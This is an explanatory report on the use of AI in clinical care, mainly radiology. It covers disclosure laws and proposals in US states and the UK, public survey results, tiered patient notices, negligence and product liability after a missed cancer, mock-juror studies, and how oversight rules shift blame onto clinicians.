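| Texas, House Bill 149 | A provider uses AI in a health service or treatment | Unclear, because the required notice is about interacting with AI |
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | Generative AI produces a clinical message to a patient | No |
| Utah | A client interacts with generative AI in a high-risk exchange | No |

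The California law exempts AI-generated messages from its disclosure requirement if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed them. If software writes a letter telling a woman that her mammogram is clear, the hospital must label the letter as AI-generated unless a nurse reads and reviews it first. But people who edit AI drafts can become less thorough with practice, so a careful hospital might label the letter even after a nurse has reviewed it.

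### The UK's proposed expectation and the research behind it

The UK's National Commission recommended what the MHRA calls a "new expectation to be informed" and a proportionate approach to telling patients about AI. The government has accepted the recommendation, but an expectation is weaker than a legal right. The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026) lists clearer information for patients and better opportunities to raise concerns among the possible benefits.

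The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Patients and the public asked for consistent involvement, consent and clarity about the role of AI, while professionals wanted a proportionate approach to explaining it (HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). People chose whether to respond, so their answers do not represent the whole population.

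In the Health Foundation's workshops, 78 people who broadly reflected the UK population put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption of AI, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found across its research that people accept AI more readily for administrative work than for diagnosis or treatment.

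A much larger survey, the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), questioned 8,000 members of the UK public and 2,000 NHS staff in August and September 2025. Among the public, 70% preferred a human check of AI output over faster results, and 72% wanted strong evidence requirements even if this delayed new tools (Digital Health's *Support for NHS tech and AI is not evenly distributed, finds study*). Staff were more positive about technology than the public, but the share who thought it made care worse had risen from 6% to 19% in a year.

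These answers show that people want a human check, but not that they want a notice about every tool. In a US survey that addressed notices more directly, about 63% of 2,021 adults said it was very important to them to be notified about the use of AI in their care (Platt, Nong and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2024). Respondents did not have to choose between a short general notice and a separate one for each tool, which is the choice hospitals face.

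### Whether to tell every patient about every tool

Patients who know that an AI tool is used in their care can act on that knowledge. A woman with a lump can ask whether anyone told the radiologist about it, since the software analyses only the image. A patient with a late diagnosis can ask for the AI result before the hospital deletes the logs. Secrecy is also a risk for hospitals, because patients who learn from a newspaper that software helped read their scans may reasonably wonder what else the hospital has not told them.

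Telling patients about every use of AI has drawbacks, though. One CT scan may involve software that sharpens the image, moves it up the worklist, measures a nodule and drafts the report. Four notices would make it harder to spot the one fact a patient may care about, such as whether a person looked at the scan. Notices can also make patients less satisfied with good care. In a 2025 experiment with more than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system, participants were slightly less satisfied with a message when they learned that AI had written it, although they tended to prefer the AI's messages to those written by people.

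Asking for consent to each tool would be harder still. An imaging specialist quoted by TechRound says that imaging staff do not always meet patients and cannot remove the AI interpretation from selected tests. A department in that position cannot act on a patient's refusal, so telling patients that AI is a fixed part of the service is more honest than asking their permission.

Both sides have valid concerns, and a hospital can address most of them by basing the notice it gives patients on how much the tool changes the human reading.

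| Use of AI | Suitable notice |
|---|---|
| Improves image quality, or changes the worklist order while every scan gets its usual reading | A general statement on the website and in the privacy notice |
| Gives marks or scores to a clinician who reads every image | A sentence in the appointment letter and the result letter |
| Reduces the number of human readers for some patients | An explanation before the examination, with a contact for questions |
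| Reports some images without a human reader | An explanation before the examination, a label on the result, and a way to request a human reading |

For a tool that marks mammograms, the letter could read: "Computer software also analysed your images. A radiologist read them and decided on your result. If you have questions, call this number." The second sentence must be true, so the rota has to allow radiologists enough time to read the images properly.

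Patients need more information after serious harm. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires health providers registered with the Care Quality Commission to tell the patient about a notifiable safety incident, apologise and explain what they know. If software contributed to a missed cancer, an honest explanation would include that, even if nobody had told the patient about AI before the examination.

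### One missed cancer, two versions of the case

Suppose a radiologist using an AI tool clears a 56-year-old woman after a screening mammogram that shows a small mass. Fourteen months later, doctors find a larger cancer in the same place, and it has spread to her lymph nodes. Consider two versions of this case, with the same image, decision and harm but different output from the tool. In the first, the tool marked nothing, and the radiologist followed it. In the second, the tool marked the mass with a score of 8 out of 10, and the radiologist dismissed the mark as overlapping normal tissue.

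To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that her radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her harm by doing so. The duty is rarely in dispute. In England, a doctor generally breaches it by acting in a way that no responsible body of doctors would support, though a court can reject a professional practice that has no logical basis. US states use similar tests, based on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done.

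If the tool marked nothing, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist reading the whole image would have found the mass. The blank result is a poor defence, because the labelling of such tools requires a full reading. If the log shows that the radiologist had the images open for six seconds, the woman's lawyer will argue that nobody really searched them. But a small mass can be obvious only to someone who already knows where the cancer is, so expert witnesses should read the original images without that knowledge.

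When a radiologist dismissed a correct mark, the dispute is about their judgement, not whether they noticed the mass. Dismissing a mark cannot be negligent in itself, because most marks are false alarms and a radiologist who recalled every woman with one would be doing a poor job. The defence is strongest if the radiologist wrote down a reason at the time, such as "unchanged since 2022". Without one, a reasoned decision is difficult to tell from a habit of dismissing marks.

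Causation works the same way in both versions. In England, the patient has to show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better outcome. If her chance of a cure was only 45% at the time of the mammogram, the House of Lords' decision in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) means she could not recover damages for losing it. Some US states allow patients to recover damages for a lost chance.

A patient harmed by negligence will often claim against the hospital, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. In England, a state-run scheme pays such claims for NHS hospitals. Many US radiologists work for independent groups, so the patient may have to sue the group instead, though courts sometimes hold a hospital liable if it appeared to provide the service itself.

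The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it set a reading target that left no time for a full search, ignored a warning about an update, or used a threshold it had never tested on its machines. These failures matter most when the tool marked nothing, because the patient then depends entirely on the radiologist's search. The AI Act gives the patient no separate right to compensation, but from August 2028 a breach of the hospital's duties under Article 26 could help show that it was careless.

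### When the manufacturer is liable

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's product liability law of 1985, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date, so the old rules still apply to a tool the hospital installed earlier. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, which was open to dispute under the 1985 law.

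The patient does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. She must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Proving a defect in AI software would be nearly impossible for most patients, so the directive helps them in several ways:

- Once she has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
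- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects in software updates that it controls.

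A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed cancer does not prove that a tool is defective. If the manufacturer truthfully states that the tool misses 15% of cancers, an ordinary miss probably does not make it defective. The woman would have a much stronger case if the tool missed 40% of cancers on her hospital's make of X-ray machine and the instructions did not mention it.

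The manufacturer may reply that the tool was only an aid and that the radiologist should have found the mass. Article 13 of the directive limits this defence. If a defect and another person's mistake both caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same, although national law may let it recover part of the compensation from the hospital. The defence can still work indirectly, because instructions that call for a full human reading reduce the safety that people can expect from the software alone.

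If the tool correctly marked a mass and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the patient has almost no claim against the manufacturer, because the product worked. She can still bring a claim against the radiologist and the hospital under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old EU directive, and it is uncertain whether the Act treats standalone software as a product. Browne Jacobson reports that in each group that answered the National Commission's call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the legal framework on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has confirmed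 that AI has no legal personality, so a patient can sue only the people and organisations behind the software, not the software itself.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. FDA clearance generally does not block product liability claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance by comparison with an existing device is not a full safety review. But many states apply the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. If a diagnostic tool's instructions warned that it often misses small masses, a patient who never saw them would have a weak failure-to-warn claim against the manufacturer, and attention would shift to the radiologist who received the warning.

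### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In an experiment published in NEJM AI, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects jurors' views. They gave 1,334 US adults a written case in which a patient sues a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

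| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed, jurors told how often AI flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI result, the share of participants who sided with the patient was 13 to 17 percentage points higher than when no AI was used. Agreeing with a wrong result gave the radiologist little protection, since the small differences from the cases without AI could easily be due to chance. Telling participants how often the tool's flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case but made little difference in the lung cancer case.

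In a smaller follow-up by the same group, about three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI result already available. Just over half did so when the radiologist had looked at it both before and after seeing the result. Recording an opinion before seeing the AI result may therefore protect radiologists in court, though the evidence that it helps them catch errors is weak.

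In an earlier experiment on treatment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, after which the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. They did not similarly favour doctors who rejected advice to give an unusual dose. Following AI advice therefore seems to protect a doctor most when the advice matches ordinary practice.

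These participants answered alone after reading a short text, whereas jurors in a real trial hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case. In England a judge without a jury decides nearly all clinical negligence claims, and civil juries are rare in the EU. The results are still useful evidence of what US radiologists may fear, and fear of a lawsuit can change behaviour whether or not it is justified.

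That fear gives radiologists a reason to recall every woman the tool flags, since patients seldom sue over a needless recall. The AI Act is meant to make overseers feel free to reject an output, but a lawsuit is most likely when they reject a correct one.

### Whether oversight shifts the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that a human operator can protect the technology and its owners by absorbing the blame.

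In radiology, oversight rules seem to direct blame for errors towards the radiologist. The hospital names an overseer, the labelling makes the radiologist the sole decision-maker, and the log records who signed. If the radiologist had 20 seconds for the images and the tool marked nothing, the radiologist is the easiest person to blame despite being the least able to prevent the error. The manufacturer chose how the software works and the hospital chose the reading target, but neither appears on the report.

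Defenders of oversight can reply that a patient needs someone clearly responsible. If clinicians had no duty, the woman whose radiologist dismissed a correct mark would have no claim, because the software was not defective. A clinician is also the only person who can combine the image with the patient's history before the harm happens, and some responsibility gives them a reason to look carefully. When a radiologist is held responsible, their employer or insurer normally pays.

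This reply is convincing about compensation but not about blame. A radiologist whose hospital pays the claim can still face an investigation by a professional regulator, lose the confidence of colleagues and spend years in litigation, and insurance does not help with any of these. The objection is therefore a good reason to judge the clinician's duty by what the clinician could have done with the time, information and authority available, but not to abolish it.

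The National Commission's proposals go some way towards this by sharing responsibility between manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators. According to HTN, the Commission also wants the UK government to bring health organisations together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. Contracts can help in the meantime. A hospital should refuse a clause that makes it or its staff liable for every output a clinician accepts, and should require the supplier to provide technical evidence after an incident.

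After a missed cancer, the hospital's investigation should examine the reading session as well as the image: how many examinations the radiologist had read, how long each took, what the screen showed and whether the department knew about the tool's weakness. If several colleagues working at the same pace also miss the mass, the reading target is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

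Some countries separate compensation from blame. Under Sweden's patient insurance, an injured patient does not have to prove negligence. For a missed diagnosis, the main issue is whether an experienced specialist would have interpreted the findings correctly. The woman in the example could receive compensation on that basis whether the radiologist had followed the algorithm's blank result or dismissed its correct mark. The hospital could investigate the error without first having to find someone at fault.
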